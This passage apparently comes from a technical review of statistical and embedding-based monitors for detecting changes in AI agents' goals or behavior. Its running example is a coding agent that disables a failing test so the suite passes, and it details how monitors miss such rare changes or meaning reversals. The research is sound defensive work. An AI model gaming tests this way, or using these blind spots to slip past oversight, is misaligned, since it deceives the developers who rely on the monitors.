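The 7 percent comes from one rejection in 15 comparisons. Even if the comparisons were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval would extend to about 32 percent. In another experiment with six models, instructions from an agent framework caused two false positives for the tool-choice test, and four and six for the two text-based tests.

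### Why actions are steadier than text

Summarizing an agent's action by its tool choice leaves out most of what a system prompt changes. For example, one model may write "I'll send that now" and another "Happy to help! Sending your greeting", texts that match at almost no position, before both call the Gmail tool.

Small changes also accumulate in text. Suppose a system prompt has a 2 percent chance of altering each token. The chance that 50 tokens all stay the same is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 percent, and the text may diverge after the first difference. A single tool choice with the same 2 percent chance of changing would stay the same 98 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also attribute the steadiness of tool choices to training, which builds lasting tool preferences into the weights. Three models fine-tuned with the same Hermes recipe each stayed closer to the model it came from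 than to the other two.

However, discarding information can hide changes. The tool-choice test accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B that both text-based tests rejected. This is a failure only if the tester wants to detect quantization.

The same goes for system prompts. The text-based tests correctly detected that the distribution of answers had changed, but Wang and colleagues call the alarms false because they want to know only whether the weights are the same. Zhu and colleagues count a hidden system prompt that removes a model's safeguards among the changes a test should detect, even though it doesn't change the weights either. Chauvin and colleagues note that altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025. A test that ignores system prompts could miss one of the easiest ways to change an agent's goals.

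### What a model's tool preferences leave out

An agent's choice between Gmail and Outlook is almost unrelated to its goal, because the experiment deliberately makes the tools equivalent. An agent that wants to fix bugs and one that wants the test suite to pass have the same reason to pick either tool. This choice therefore adds about zero to the sum that defines a goal-relevant change. One possible exception is an agent that starts to favor one company's products to benefit that company, but the test couldn't distinguish this from a harmless habit.

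The comparison can also miss a change in goals, since two agents can have the same tool preferences but pursue different goals. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 templates. The test didn't distinguish the two models on those templates, but it did on 12 new ones. Agreement on the sampled tasks is therefore weak evidence of agreement on other tasks.

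Browser agents can also be identified from their behavior. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier used records of what an agent did on web pages to identify the model behind it, and was right about ten times as often as chance. It relied mostly on timing. When the researchers added delays and retrained it, it relied more on features such as where the agent clicked. These features are good for recognizing a model, but a small change in where an agent clicks doesn't mean that its goals have changed.

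Wang and colleagues also tested a partial change by letting GPT-4o-mini answer a share of the requests meant for GPT-4o. The test statistic, in units of $10^{-5}$, was 0.75 when GPT-4o answered every request and 6.7 when GPT-4o-mini did. In theory, the increase above 0.75 should grow with the square of GPT-4o-mini's share. At a share of 60 percent, the predicted value is $0.75 + 0.6^2 \times 5.95$, or 2.9, which matches the measured value. The test detected the substitution at a share of 60 percent but not at 50 percent.

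By the same formula, replacing 1 percent of the answers would add only 0.0006 to a background of 0.75. The test might therefore miss an agent that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, even though it detected all 630 complete substitutions.

### Reworded prompts and altered tasks

Raj and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed its instructions or surroundings. They used GPT-5-mini in the Codex harness and Kimi K2 in the OpenHands harness. The tasks came from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), Spider2-DBT (transforming data) and BFCL (calling the right functions).

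Some changes affected only the instructions. The researchers paraphrased them, translated them into another language and back, or added typos and irrelevant text. Other changes altered the task itself. For example, the agent had to fetch the bug report from a simulated issue tracker, work with a database whose columns were in a new order, or write its answer in XML instead of JSON.

The framework uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), but the main results are two similarity scores that equal 1 for identical runs. The composition score compares how often the agent takes each kind of action. The order score compares the sequences of actions using edit distance.

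| Agent | Altered task | Composition | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Bug report in an issue tracker | 0.970 | 0.584 |
| Kimi K2 | Bug report in an issue tracker | 0.931 | 0.549 |
| GPT-5-mini | Altered databases | 0.96–0.98 | 0.64–0.65 |
| Kimi K2 | Altered databases | 0.83–0.86 | 0.43 |
| Kimi K2 | Answer in XML | 0.601 | 0.571 |

With the issue tracker, both agents used nearly the same mix of actions but in a different order. Kimi K2 solved only 25 percent of these tasks. Rewording the instructions had milder effects, and pass or fail results usually stayed the same, with agreement between 0.75 and 0.90.

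An agent's steps vary between runs even when nothing has changed, so a low similarity score doesn't by itself show that the distribution has shifted. To find out whether the runs differ more than usual, a tester also needs to measure how similar runs are within each condition, as MMD does.

The XML result shows that a large shift can have an ordinary cause. Kimi K2 kept producing malformed XML, so its success rate fell to 0.1 percent. In one run, it repeated a file-editing call without a required parameter until it hit the five-minute time limit. It could do the same tasks when the answer was in JSON. A distribution test should easily detect this change, but there is no reason to infer a new goal, because the weights are the same and the formatting problem explains the behavior.

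Even rewording a request can accidentally change the task. In one example, a request for the color codes of navy, purple and maroon became a request for navy blue, purple and burgundy. The agent passed the first version and failed the second, but maroon and burgundy are different colors. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether a paraphrase preserves the meaning. A tester who assumes that all rewordings are harmless could therefore count it as an error when the agent follows the changed instructions.

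### What the action labels miss

The composition scores are high partly because of the labels. On the database tasks, GPT-5-mini's runs consisted almost entirely of one kind of action, running a shell command. Two runs made up entirely of that label have the same composition, even if their commands do different things.

The order score isn't much better in this case, because the edit distance between two runs whose commands all have the same label is the difference in their lengths. A run of 26 commands and one of 40 would get an order score of 1 − 14/40, or 0.65, which is about what GPT-5-mini scored. GPT-5-mini's low order score may therefore mostly reflect how many commands it ran.

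Raj and colleagues noticed a related problem when they tried to locate the differences. In GPT-5-mini's runs, 70 percent of the edits appeared in the first fifth of the sequence, but this was an artifact of the method. When labels are identical, the algorithm can place the edits anywhere, and the researchers' weighting favored early positions. The result was more believable for Kimi K2, which used more varied actions. After the researchers reordered the database columns, Kimi K2 explored the data much as before and diverged later, when it wrote queries that used the column names.

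They conclude that trajectory metrics need to include the content of commands. This is essential in the running example if the coding agent does everything through shell commands, because editing the source code and disabling the failing test then have the same label. Change B could therefore leave both composition and order unchanged. Including the commands would fix this, but it would also introduce many harmless differences in file names and formatting.

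### Scoring recorded actions without running the agent

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, keep the content of actions and avoid running the agent. They take a fixed collection of recorded trajectories and compute the log probability each agent assigns to every recorded action, given the history before it. They subtract each agent's average from its log probabilities, since some models are more confident about everything, and measure the distance between the resulting lists.

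The aim is to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' trajectory distributions. For agents $i$ and $j$ this is

$$K_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_i\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_j(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where the average is over runs of agent $i$. The task and environment factors cancel, as they do for two goals. If the agents are similar and the recorded histories resemble the ones they reach themselves, then

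$$K_{ij}\approx\frac{\bar L}{2}\,D^2,$$

where $\bar L$ is the average number of actions per recorded run and $D^2$ is the average squared difference between the two lists.

The estimate is close to the true divergence when two agents behave similarly, but it is too high when they differ a lot, because squaring exaggerates large differences. Suppose each agent makes a single choice between two actions, and one agent picks each action half the time. If the other splits 60 to 40, the true divergence is 0.0204 and the estimate is 0.0206. If the other splits 99 to 1, the true divergence is 1.61 and the estimate is 2.64.

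To check the method, Fujikawa and colleagues ran eight models on 988 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and had every model score every run. The estimated distances ranked the 28 pairs of models from most to least alike in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.95 with the measured divergence. But the estimates were typically 7.5 times too large, and adding more recorded trajectories didn't reduce the error, so they are a poor guide to how much two agents differ.

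The map also predicted how agents acted. Across 100 models, each model's ALFWorld action sequences were 0.88 standard deviations closer to those of its five nearest neighbors on the map than to those of other models. The figure was 0.40 when the five models closest in size were used instead, and 0.60 when the neighbors on the map had to come from other model families. The effect disappeared beyond about the thirtieth neighbor and was weaker on three other benchmarks.

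The effects of harness changes were also partly predictable. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the combined effect of adding two components, such as a planning step and a memory search, was in roughly the same direction as the sum of their separate effects (median cosine 0.90). On ALFWorld, the median cosine was only 0.63. A tester could use such sums to estimate how much of a shift comes from a harness update, but the remainder would be too uncertain to attribute to the model with much confidence.

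Scoring recorded actions helps detect changes in rare behavior. Suppose the tester has one trajectory in which an agent disables a failing test, and an update raises the probability of that action from 0.0001 to 0.01. The tester can find this hundredfold increase by computing the action's probability before and after the update, without running the agent hundreds of times to see the action occur.

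It would still be easy to overlook in the overall distance. The log probability rises by 4.6, and the square of that rise is about 21. Averaged over the 10,388 actions in the collection for the 100 models, this adds only 0.002 to $D^2$. The tester should therefore examine that action separately.

This method requires a recorded example of the behavior. Fujikawa and colleagues note that it can't measure differences in situations that the recorded trajectories never reach. A command that disables a test can also be written in many ways, and the probability of one wording may stay low while another becomes common. The tester also needs the model's probabilities for text the model didn't write, which many commercial APIs don't provide.

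### Whether a detected change matters

These experiments show that distribution tests can detect many real changes, sometimes very small ones. The size of a shift is a much less reliable guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that MMD explained about 39 percent of the variation in accuracy differences between models on programming problems. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy because both models did badly in different ways. For example, Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B wrote incorrect code, while a 4-bit version wrote nonsense.

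None of these experiments compares a change of goal with a harmless change of similar size. Even a test with high power to detect quantization or fine-tuning could respond as strongly to the harmless change as to the change of goal.

An alternative is to test directly for harm, as the permutation test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) does by checking for a loss of accuracy. It detected significant losses after the researchers removed some of a model's weights or limited it to 32,000 tokens of context. A rerun of the unchanged model, and a version that stored its working memory at 8-bit precision, were effectively as accurate as the original. Such a test is much more useful than one that flags every difference in wording, but it requires the right measure of success.

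A passing test suite would be the wrong measure of the coding agent's success. In the reference set, 95 percent of runs end in a patch or a rewrite, and we can assume that the suite then passes. Under change B, another 1 percent of runs pass because the agent has disabled the failing test, so measured success rises to 96 percent and a test for lost accuracy would not detect the change.

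## Experiments on embeddings: missed reversals and harmless rewording

Embeddings keep some of the content that action labels discard. Developers train embedding models, or encoders, to give texts with similar meanings nearby vectors, so a monitor can measure how far the vectors for an agent's plans, messages or commands have moved. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) recommends combining such measures with word-overlap scores, which count harmless paraphrases as drift and can miss subtle changes in meaning. In experiments so far, embeddings have often made both mistakes too.

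### How embedding monitors work

The simplest monitors compare two texts by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of their vectors after each is scaled to length 1. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The monitor raises an alarm when the similarity falls below a fixed threshold. For example, *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for self-improving models, measures drift as (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine is between a baseline answer and the current one. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) similarly uses cosine distance as a proxy for a change in meaning when looking for malicious instructions in prompts.

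A monitor can compare two sets of texts by averaging the vectors in each set and measuring the distance between the averages. This is the same as MMD with the inner product as its kernel, so it misses any change that does not move the average. MMD with a Gaussian kernel can detect such changes, but the tester has to choose a bandwidth. In the simulations in *Balancing Efficiency and Sensitivity in Embedding-Based Concept Drift Detection for Deep Learning* (Bruin, 2025), measures that compare vectors directly reacted quickly to small shifts but soon stopped rising as the drift grew.

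A trajectory contains many texts, so the tester also has to decide what to embed. Ayyad and colleagues embed each action together with the environment's response, as a vector of 768 numbers. They describe a trajectory by the mean and standard deviation of these vectors, plus the vectors for the first, middle and last steps, 3,840 numbers in all. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes embedding the reasoning that an agent writes before each action. It treats a large, lasting shift as a reason for review, but warns that stable embeddings don't prove that the agent's hidden reasoning is unchanged.

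### How averaging hides a decisive step

In one example from Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness becomes an instruction to administer it. The two sentences have a cosine of 0.9608. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1, the distance is

$$\|u-v\|=\sqrt{2(1-\cos(u,v))},$$

which here is about 0.28. Suppose that an agent makes this change in one step of a 200-step run and the other 199 steps stay the same. The average vector then moves by 0.28/200, or 0.0014. If the agent makes the change in only one run out of a hundred, as in change B, the average over all runs moves by 0.000014.

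If step vectors typically lie 0.5 from their long-run average and vary independently, ordinary variation will typically shift the average of 200 steps by $0.5/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.035, which is 25 times the effect of reversing the instruction. Longer runs make the reversal harder to detect, because the effect of one step is divided by the number of steps, while this variation is divided only by its square root. In a real run, later steps would probably change as well, which would make the reversal easier to detect.

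Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove a related result about how poorly an average represents its parts. If $k$ vectors of length 1 have an average cosine distance of $D$ from one another, their average cosine distance from the pooled vector is

$$1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}D}.$$

For 200 steps, this is about 0.10 if $D$ is 0.2 and 0.29 if $D$ is 0.5. The average resembles each step less when the steps are varied, as they are for an agent that reads files, edits code and runs tests.

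Embedding the whole text doesn't avoid the problem. When the researchers had an encoder read ten sentences as a single text, the text's vector still tended to be farther from the sentences' vectors when the sentences were more varied (rank correlation 0.88). *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) likewise finds that negation and other alterations change the embedding of a full-length text less than that of a short sentence.

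The additional vectors that Ayyad and colleagues use would help if the decisive step were the first, middle or last. Applying MMD to individual steps avoids averaging within a run, but rare changes still have little effect on the result. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 1, changing one step in 200 by a distance of 0.28 gives a squared MMD of about 0.000004. A monitor could instead score every step and report the most unusual one. There would then be 200 chances per run for a false alarm, and the encoder would still have to place the reversed step far enough from the original.

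### A guard that missed every change in meaning

Frias audited a drift guard from a deployed agent system. The guard compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction, for example by deleting a constraint, negating it or changing a quantity. The guard caught none of them, because their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997.

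The guard also accepted 15 faithful rewrites, whose cosines ranged from 0.869 to 0.993. This range overlaps almost completely with that of the broken rewrites, so moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Even a threshold chosen with knowledge of the correct answers had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of broken rewrites caught and the share of faithful ones accepted, so a guard that accepts everything scores 0.5.

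The guard's scores were least useful when a rewrite weakened "must" to "should" or changed a number or unit; they were more useful for negation. For an agent, weakening "must" could turn a ban on disabling tests into a suggestion, and changing a number could raise a limit of ten deleted files to a thousand.

Reversing an instruction usually means changing a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. Frias measured word overlap as the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in either. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A similarity score that mainly tracks wording will therefore be higher for the reversal than for the restatement.

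To separate wording from meaning, Frias built a set of 80 sentence pairs that crosses the two. A coding agent's instruction "Never disable a failing test" could produce the following four kinds of pair:

| | Most words shared | Few words shared |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | "Never disable any failing test" | "If a check breaks, leave it switched on" |
| Opposite decision | "Always disable a failing test" | "If a check breaks, switch it off" |

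Frias tested nine encoder configurations on two tasks, each with ten original sentences and ten pairs of each kind. Frias measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair from one group scores higher than one from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All nine separated pairs with high word overlap from pairs with low overlap almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. When overlap was held constant, their AUROC for separating pairs with the same decision from pairs with opposite decisions ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The deployed guard's encoder scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

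### What better encoders can and can't fix

The two strongest encoders did much better, separating reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both kinds of rewrite shared about 72 percent of their words with the original. So embeddings don't necessarily discard the difference between an instruction and its opposite. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) similarly concludes that models that match text to images encode negation in their text vectors, but that cosine similarity detects it poorly. Adding "not" moved the text vector by 31 percent of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts.

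Encoders differ in this respect. In the audio models that *The Sound of Absence* (2026) examines, a negated description was at least as close to its affirmative version as to a paraphrase with the same meaning. In one model, negating a description moved its vector only 12 percent as far as changing the sound it named.

A badly built set of examples can make embeddings look worse than they are. When Frias compared only one-word reversals with full restatements, every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every restatement in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task, giving an AUROC of exactly 0. Results on the balanced set showed that word overlap was responsible. Frias withdrew two of the study's headline claims after finding that they rested on the same unfair comparison.

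But the unfair comparison resembles what a monitor will encounter in use, because people and models do write reversals with few edits. This may be why simple repairs failed. Frias tried three, first on the guard's original test texts and then on texts written in a separate session:

| Repair | Original texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| A better encoder with the same kind of threshold | 0.485 | 0.433 |
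| Cosine combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| A model that reads both texts and judges whether they conflict | 0.831 | 0.533 |

Guessing would score 0.5 in every row. Frias had predicted that the second repair would pass. It seemed to work on the original texts because the faithful rewrites there shared few words with the instructions, but in the separately written texts that word overlap ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. A developer who tested the repair only on the original texts would have put it into use.

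The evidence is limited. Each task had only ten pairs of each kind, and the 95 percent interval for the highest AUROC, 0.90, runs from 0.73 to 1.00. One model generated the texts, and one person labeled them. The "separate author" of the second set was another model session, not another person. Frias tested only one deployed system from end to end.

A two-sample test also has an advantage over this guard, because it compares a shift with the variation in the reference set instead of with a fixed threshold. If an agent reversed the same instruction in every run, a test could detect even a small, consistent movement. But that movement would be hard to tell from harmless rewording. In the comparison of natural reversals with full restatements, the restatements moved the vectors 2.6 to 10.3 times as far. Suppose one update rewords an agent's plans and another reverses them. If each moves the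 vectors in a consistent direction and the rewording moves them five times as far, then with the inner product as the kernel, the harmless update has 25 times the squared MMD of the reversal.

### When the explanation changes but the code doesn't

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) provides an example of the opposite error. Ismailov and Asanova gave language models 50 programming problems and changed the wording in up to ten steps. In one version, another model replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. For example, one problem asked for the number of segments in a text, defined as unbroken runs of non-space characters. The word "characters" became "scalars", then "glyphs", "graphemes", "phonemes" and finally "morphemes". Every model kept writing the same basic program, which split the text at the spaces.

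For three reasoning models, Ismailov and Asanova also embedded the explanation that came with each program and measured its cosine distance from the explanation for the original problem. Replacing the descriptive function name with a neutral one brought the median distance to about 0.24. As the jargon accumulated, a quarter of the explanations reached a distance of about 0.35 or more. They consider a distance above about 0.30 noticeable to a human reader. Yet more than half of the explanations at least that far from the original came with code that still passed the original tests.

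A monitor of the explanations would therefore have flagged many runs whose code still did the original job. The distance also seems to have been a poor predictor of whether the code would pass. About half of the programs in this version of the experiment passed across all models, so those with very different explanations passed about as often as the rest. Some of the distance may have come from random sampling, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and their explanations would have varied even without the edits.

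These alarms can't all be called harmless, though. The jargon was meant to change the task subtly, so a model that still passed the original tests may have ignored the new instructions. Some edited problems may also have had the same solution as before. The result shows that a model's explanation can change a lot without a matching change in what its code does, but not that the model was right to leave the code alone.

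Embedding distance is also a poor guide to which answers will change when a question is reworded. *PSF-Med* (2026) paraphrased questions for medical image models and found that the correlation between embedding distance and changed answers had a magnitude of only 0.09 across individual paraphrases, but was 0.89 across types of paraphrase. Paraphrases that involved negation had both the largest average distance and the highest rate of changed answers, 39.4 percent. An embedding monitor might therefore identify a risky type of rewording but still be almost useless for judging a particular case.

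### Comparing texts with examples of good and bad behavior

A monitor can measure movement toward particular behaviors instead of all movement. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) does this with anchors, which are short texts that describe desired behavior or known mistakes. The program embeds a user's prompt, averages its cosine similarities to the three closest good anchors, and subtracts the average for the three closest bad anchors. It warns the agent if the result is below −0.032 or if the prompt is very close to any bad anchor.

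The wording of the anchors mattered most. With abstract maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUROC on 100 hand-written prompts was 0.51. Rewriting them as concrete first-person actions, such as checking a deployment by visiting the live site, raised it to 0.79. Switching to a multilingual encoder raised it to 0.84. Adding ten anchors based on prompts that the program had misclassified raised it to 0.92, but this figure is inflated because the test reused those prompts. For comparison, an encoder with a generic list of warning phrases scored 0.75.

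In the abstract, Wang also reports an AUROC of 0.83 on prompts from real coding sessions, but in the evaluation section he or she describes those results as still to come. The program does run in real coding agents, and Wang estimates that filtering out automatic system messages there removed about 80 percent of the false alerts.

The program has a more basic limitation for detecting changed goals, because it scores the user's prompts and not the agent's actions. If an update changed the agent's goal but the prompts stayed the same, the scores would not change. A tester could instead compare the agent's actions with anchors, including a bad one such as "I disable the failing test so that the suite passes." But an encoder that mainly tracks wording might place "I restore the disabled test so that the suite catches the bug" close to that anchor.

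The warnings had little effect on behavior. Wang gave 20 risky prompts to six models, with and without the warning, and had another model score the answers from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.830 to 0.840 with the warning, which could easily be chance. Of four kinds of behavior, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, by 0.071, and that improvement would not be significant after a standard correction for four comparisons.

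### Learning a direction for one trait

Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, learn which direction in embedding space corresponds to a trait. They apply this to skill files, the written instructions that tell an agent how to do particular jobs. If $e_{\text{before}}$ and $e_{\text{after}}$ are the vectors of a file before and after an edit, each scaled to length 1, the edit's score is

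$$w\cdot\frac{e_{\text{after}}-e_{\text{before}}}{\|e_{\text{after}}-e_{\text{before}}\|}+b.$$

A regression on labeled edits determines the direction $w$ and the constant $b$. A positive score means the edit makes the agent more inclined to seek sensitive data, such as passwords.

This addresses the weakness of plain distance, because even large movements at right angles to $w$ don't affect the score. Leshin and colleagues also prompt the encoder to focus on whether the text instructs the agent to collect credentials or private data. They took 63 real skill files and wrote 68 artificial edits that clearly increased or decreased this trait. Predicting each edit with a model trained on the others, they got the direction of the change right in 91.2 percent of cases. Keyword rules were right in 63.2 percent, and GPT-5.4 got all 68 right by reading the edits.

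The language model is therefore the more accurate judge, although the learned direction takes less compute and always gives the same edit the same score. The experiment does not measure the false-alarm rate on routine edits, because every test edit was meant to change the trait. Dividing each embedding difference by its length could cause false alarms, because it scales a corrected typo up to the same size as a complete rewrite, so a trivial edit could get a high score.

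Leshin and colleagues also ran the system on one live agent. An edit that added remote access and the ability to set up virtual machines got the largest score. That is a plausible edit to review, but they didn't measure whether the agent's behavior changed. A score for instruction files would also miss a new goal that came from retraining the model.

### Shifts that leave the average unchanged

Persistent homology, a method from topology, describes the shape of a cloud of points and can detect some changes that don't move the average vector. It grows a ball around each point and records the ball sizes at which separate clusters join and at which loops appear and fill in.

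In *Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams*, Yang compared these records before and after artificial shifts in two collections of text. When the shift rearranged the vectors without changing their average, the best topological measure had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Standard methods were better at detecting a change in the mix of subtopics, and every method had only moderate success with changes in style.

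A poor choice of bandwidth might explain MMD's disadvantage. In *How fine a change can moments see?*, Kaleche (2026) altered embeddings of forum posts while keeping their mean and covariance fixed. MMD's AUROC was 0.60 with the usual median bandwidth and 1.00 with a quarter of that bandwidth or less. The best topological measure also came close to 1.00, but took 4.64 milliseconds per 200 texts, compared with 1.01 for MMD. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, reached 1.00 in 0.04 milliseconds.

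Kaleche then used an optimizer to hide the change from several simple statistics, including kurtosis. Kurtosis and the topological measures mostly failed to detect it, but MMD with a suitable bandwidth still had an AUROC of 1.00. MMD also still detected the change when an attack targeted it directly, although a stronger attack might succeed.

Kaleche replaced a small share of the vectors with a tight cluster of known radius and found that the best bandwidth was roughly equal to that radius. Over 26 estimates on forum posts and news, the median ratio of the best bandwidth to the radius was 1.12. A tester who knows how tightly the new behavior will cluster can use this result to choose a bandwidth. Otherwise, testing several bandwidths is safer, especially since Reddi and colleagues found a case in which a bandwidth much larger than the median distance between points worked better.

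Neither Yang nor Kaleche tested agent trajectories. Their methods can reveal a new cluster of texts, but that cluster could equally be runs in which the agent disables tests or runs that use a harmless new report format.

### Combining many measures

Another response is to combine embeddings with other measures. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for teams of agents. It combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. They include the cosine similarity between answers to equivalent requests, the choice and order of tools, the length of answers, agreement between agents and how often people have to intervene. The index is a weighted average of these measures over a window of 50 interactions, and it signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

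Such an index can pick up changes that embeddings miss, but averaging can again hide a change in a single measure. The cosine measure has a weight of 0.10, so if it fell from 1 to 0 while the others stayed perfect, the index would drop only to 0.90. At least three measures would have to fall to 0 before a perfect score dropped below the threshold. Change B alters 1 percent of runs, so it would barely affect any of the measures. Separate alarms for each measure would be more sensitive to a change in just one, but they would need a correction for running 12 tests.

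Rath's results come from 847 simulated workflows, with no real agents. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3 percent for stable systems and 50.6 percent for drifting ones. These numbers depend on how the simulation models drift, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift or of whether the index would detect it.

In the simulation, the group of measures that includes the cosine fell least, by 45 percent, compared with 46 percent for the group that fell most. Rath suggests that this is because embeddings are less sensitive than human judges to subtle changes in meaning. A one-point difference between simulated scores is very weak support for that explanation, though Frias's audit of real encoders points the same way.

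## False alarms in continuous monitoring

The tests so far compared two sets of runs once. A developer who monitors a deployed agent repeats the comparison every day or after every run, so unwanted alarms accumulate. Some occur by chance when nothing has changed, and better statistical methods can limit these. Others correctly detect a shift, but the shift is harmless.

### How chance alarms add up

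Suppose a developer compares each day's runs with the reference set at the 5 percent level, and the agent never changes. If the daily results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is

$$1-0.95^{30}\approx 0.79.$$

False alarms average 1.5 in 30 days. If the developer tests 14 behavior scores separately and the test results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any single day is 51 percent.

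Retesting all the data collected so far causes a similar problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated 1,000 streams of biased coin flips and kept recomputing a standard lower bound on the coin's bias. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was too high 10 percent of the time, as intended. With repeated checks, the share of streams with at least one error soon passed 10 percent. Given enough time, a monitor that retests this way is certain to raise a false alarm.

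One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among all future tests, for example by giving the $i$-th test a level of

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{0.05}{i^2}.$$

These levels add up to no more than 5 percent, however long the monitoring lasts. But the level is 3 percent for the first test and only 0.003 percent for the thirtieth, so a late change is hard to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas found this correction more conservative than methods designed for continuous monitoring, because it doesn't account for how much data successive tests share.

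Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, counted false alarms in a simulation with about 30,000 records from the Adult Income dataset, which have 14 features each. Each simulated day brought a new batch drawn from the reference data itself, so there was no shift to detect. These are the average numbers of days with an alarm, out of 30:

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
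|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, sorts a feature's values into bins and adds up $(p_i-q_i)\ln(p_i/q_i)$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two samples' shares in bin $i$. Singh used ten bins and the usual alarm threshold of 0.2. With ten bins and no shift, chance differences bring the index to roughly $9/n$ on average for a batch of $n$ records, or 0.18 for a batch of 50. A developer who applied the same threshold to an agent with 50 runs a day could expect frequent alarms even without a shift.

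The other results are harder to interpret. A test at the 5 percent level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but MMD never averaged more than 0.4, so its false alarm rate was well below the stated level. Singh also writes that correcting for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the reported counts are the same with and without the correction. A monitor with few false alarms can still miss real changes. When Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, MMD detected almost nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares one feature at a time, raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of the days with drift.

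### Average run length and e-detectors

The average run length is the average number of observations until a false alarm when nothing has changed. For independent daily tests at the 5 percent level, it is 1/0.05, or 20 days. The detection delay is the average number of observations between a change and the alarm.

A suitable average run length depends on how many runs the agent completes each day. If it completes 500, an average run length of 1,000 runs allows a false alarm about every two days. Limiting false alarms to one a year requires an average run length of 182,500 runs.

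The betting test for behavior scores gives a stricter guarantee, since it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. But it reacts slowly if the change comes after a long period without one, because the bettor loses a little in a typical round even though a fair bet breaks even on average. Suppose the bettor's wealth starts at 1, shrinks by 2 percent per run before a change, and grows by 20 percent per run afterward. If the change comes after 1,000 runs, the wealth takes another 128 runs to reach the alarm threshold of 20.

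An e-detector avoids this by adding a new bettor, with a wealth of 1, before every observation. In the most common version, the monitor tracks the total wealth $M_t$ of all the bettors:

$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda_t r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the return on the bet and $\lambda_t$ determines how much of the wealth is bet. The alarm sounds when $M_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy has a positive expected return, so the expected value of $M_t$ can't exceed the amount put in, which is 1 per observation. $M_t$ is at least $1/\alpha$ at the alarm, so the average run length is at least $1/\alpha$ observations.

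In the example, an e-detector with an average run length of at least 1,000 would raise an alarm about 16 runs after the change, whether 200 or 1,000 quiet runs came before it. The drawback is that false alarms will keep occurring, although the developer can choose how rare they are.

Tracking the richest bettor's wealth instead of the bettors' total wealth gives a version of CUSUM, a classical method for detecting changes. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single run to measures of how surprising the agent's behavior is, and returns the agent to a checkpoint before it delivers its answer.

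A stream can also end before the monitor has enough evidence. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Inderjeet Singh (2026) monitored 48 tampered deployments of up to 24 tasks each in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. One monitor stopped 45 of them, and the other three ended with no alarm. Neither that monitor nor a second one raised an alarm in any of the 48 control deployments.

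### Learning what to look for

A monitor that looks only for disabled tests can detect them quickly but misses everything else. One that measures general movement in embeddings covers more kinds of change but is less sensitive to any particular one. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, try to avoid this choice by letting the monitor learn what to look for. For each new observation, their method takes four steps:

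1. Estimate from earlier observations when a change might have happened.
2. Train a classifier to tell the observations before that point from those after it.
3. Score the new observation with the classifier, and subtract the classifier's average score on a calibration set collected before monitoring began.
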